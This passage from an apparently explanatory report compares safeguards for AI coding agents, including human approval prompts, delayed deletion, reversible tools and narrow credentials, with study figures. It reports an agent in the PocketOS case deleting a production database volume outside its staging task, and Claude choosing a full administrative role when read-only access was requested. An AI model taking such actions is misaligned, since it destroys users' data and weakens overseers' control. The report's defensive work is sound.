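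Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on human approval alone. The earlier comparison assumed that a person could give a reliable answer for $20. If the person catches 13.6% of mistaken deletions, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.864 × $500,000 = $8,640, compared with $10,000 for no check and about $500 for the query.

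Fatigue leads some people to stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a single raw command.

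If an approval prompt shows only a volume's identifier, even a careful reader can't tell whether the volume holds a live database or a test copy, so their approval is only a formality. Hossain and colleagues tested what else a prompt should contain. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four prompt designs to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's stated restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
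|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Stating their combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real reviewers also see violations in far fewer than half of cases, which makes it easier to get into the habit of approving.

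An approval counts as a check only if the approver sees the original instruction, the exact target and the consequence, and can inspect the evidence. A useful approval prompt for the PocketOS deletion would have shown that the task was confined to staging, that the volume held the production database and its backups, and that deletion would take effect immediately. These facts have to come from the system rather than the agent, because an agent that mistakes the volume for a staging volume will describe it that way to the approver.

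Fewer prompts should also help. Running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach, removed 84% of them. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, assigning them reviews that fit their expertise, and separating them from anyone who benefits from an approval. A developer who works alone and is in a hurry to finish doesn't meet the last condition, because they benefit from approving the action.

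### Making the action reversible

An operator can also accept that some wrong commands will get through and make sure their effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could reach the off-site backups that saved the data.

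Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour grace period, meets the first two conditions for a limited time. According to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is frozen during that period and administrators receive an email with a link to restore it. The service still goes down, and somebody has to notice the mistake within two days. The delay also prevented a customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* from starting a replacement service, because the old volume still counted towards their storage limit. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion. If a provider offers such a command, the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it.

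*CoAgent* (2026) builds reversal into each tool. Before dropping a database, a tool saves the structure and all the rows, and it includes a script to restore them. The saved copy lasts only until the agent's session commits its work, so it doesn't replace a backup. The system can't reverse payments or emails once they go out, so it holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 tools, 203 can change something, and 115 of those are irreversible in at least some uses. Waghmare and Sufi also applied a rule of asking a person only about actions that nobody can exactly undo, with extra checks for data leaving the system, to 1,209 recorded harmless runs. The rule would have produced 1,904 prompts, slightly more than the 1,895 produced by asking before every change.

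Backups protect against an agent only if its credentials can't delete them. Narrow credentials can prevent the mistake. Crane's team believed that the token the PocketOS agent found covered only web domains. If it had, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent assumed. Narrow credentials also work against an agent that knowingly breaks a rule. But agents may ask for more access than they need. Anthropic describes a case where a user wanted read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic reviewer blocked it.

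### Comparing the safeguards

The measured effects in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Measured effect | Main cost | Failure it addresses | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | Success up 12 points; best gate made no wrong blocks | Writing and testing rules | Skipped checks that a program can do | Wrong but permitted targets |
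| Command validity check | Caught 95.8% of invalid commands | 10.0% of valid commands flagged | Malformed commands | Valid, harmful commands |
| Model-based reviewer | Blocked 83% of real dangerous actions | Model calls; 0.4% false alarms | Actions beyond the user's request | Misread consent |
| Workflow guide | Correct procedure up from 17.5% to 56.2% | About $0.40 per conversation | Missing or misordered steps | Repeated commands |
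| Human approval | Caught 13.6% of planted commands | Time and attention | Decisions reserved for the user | Habitual approval |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | No measured rate | Storage and delay | Mistaken deletions | Messages, payments, unnoticed losses |
| Narrow credentials | No measured rate | Setup and maintenance | Actions outside the task's scope | Mistakes within that scope |

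Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. In the running example, the query leaves an expected loss of $500 per deletion. If a 48-hour delay let people recover the data in nine out of ten of the remaining cases (an invented rate), the loss would fall to about $50, plus the cost of the interruption. A delay doesn't depend on anyone classifying the database correctly, so it can still help when the agent, the reviewer and the approver have all made the same mistake.
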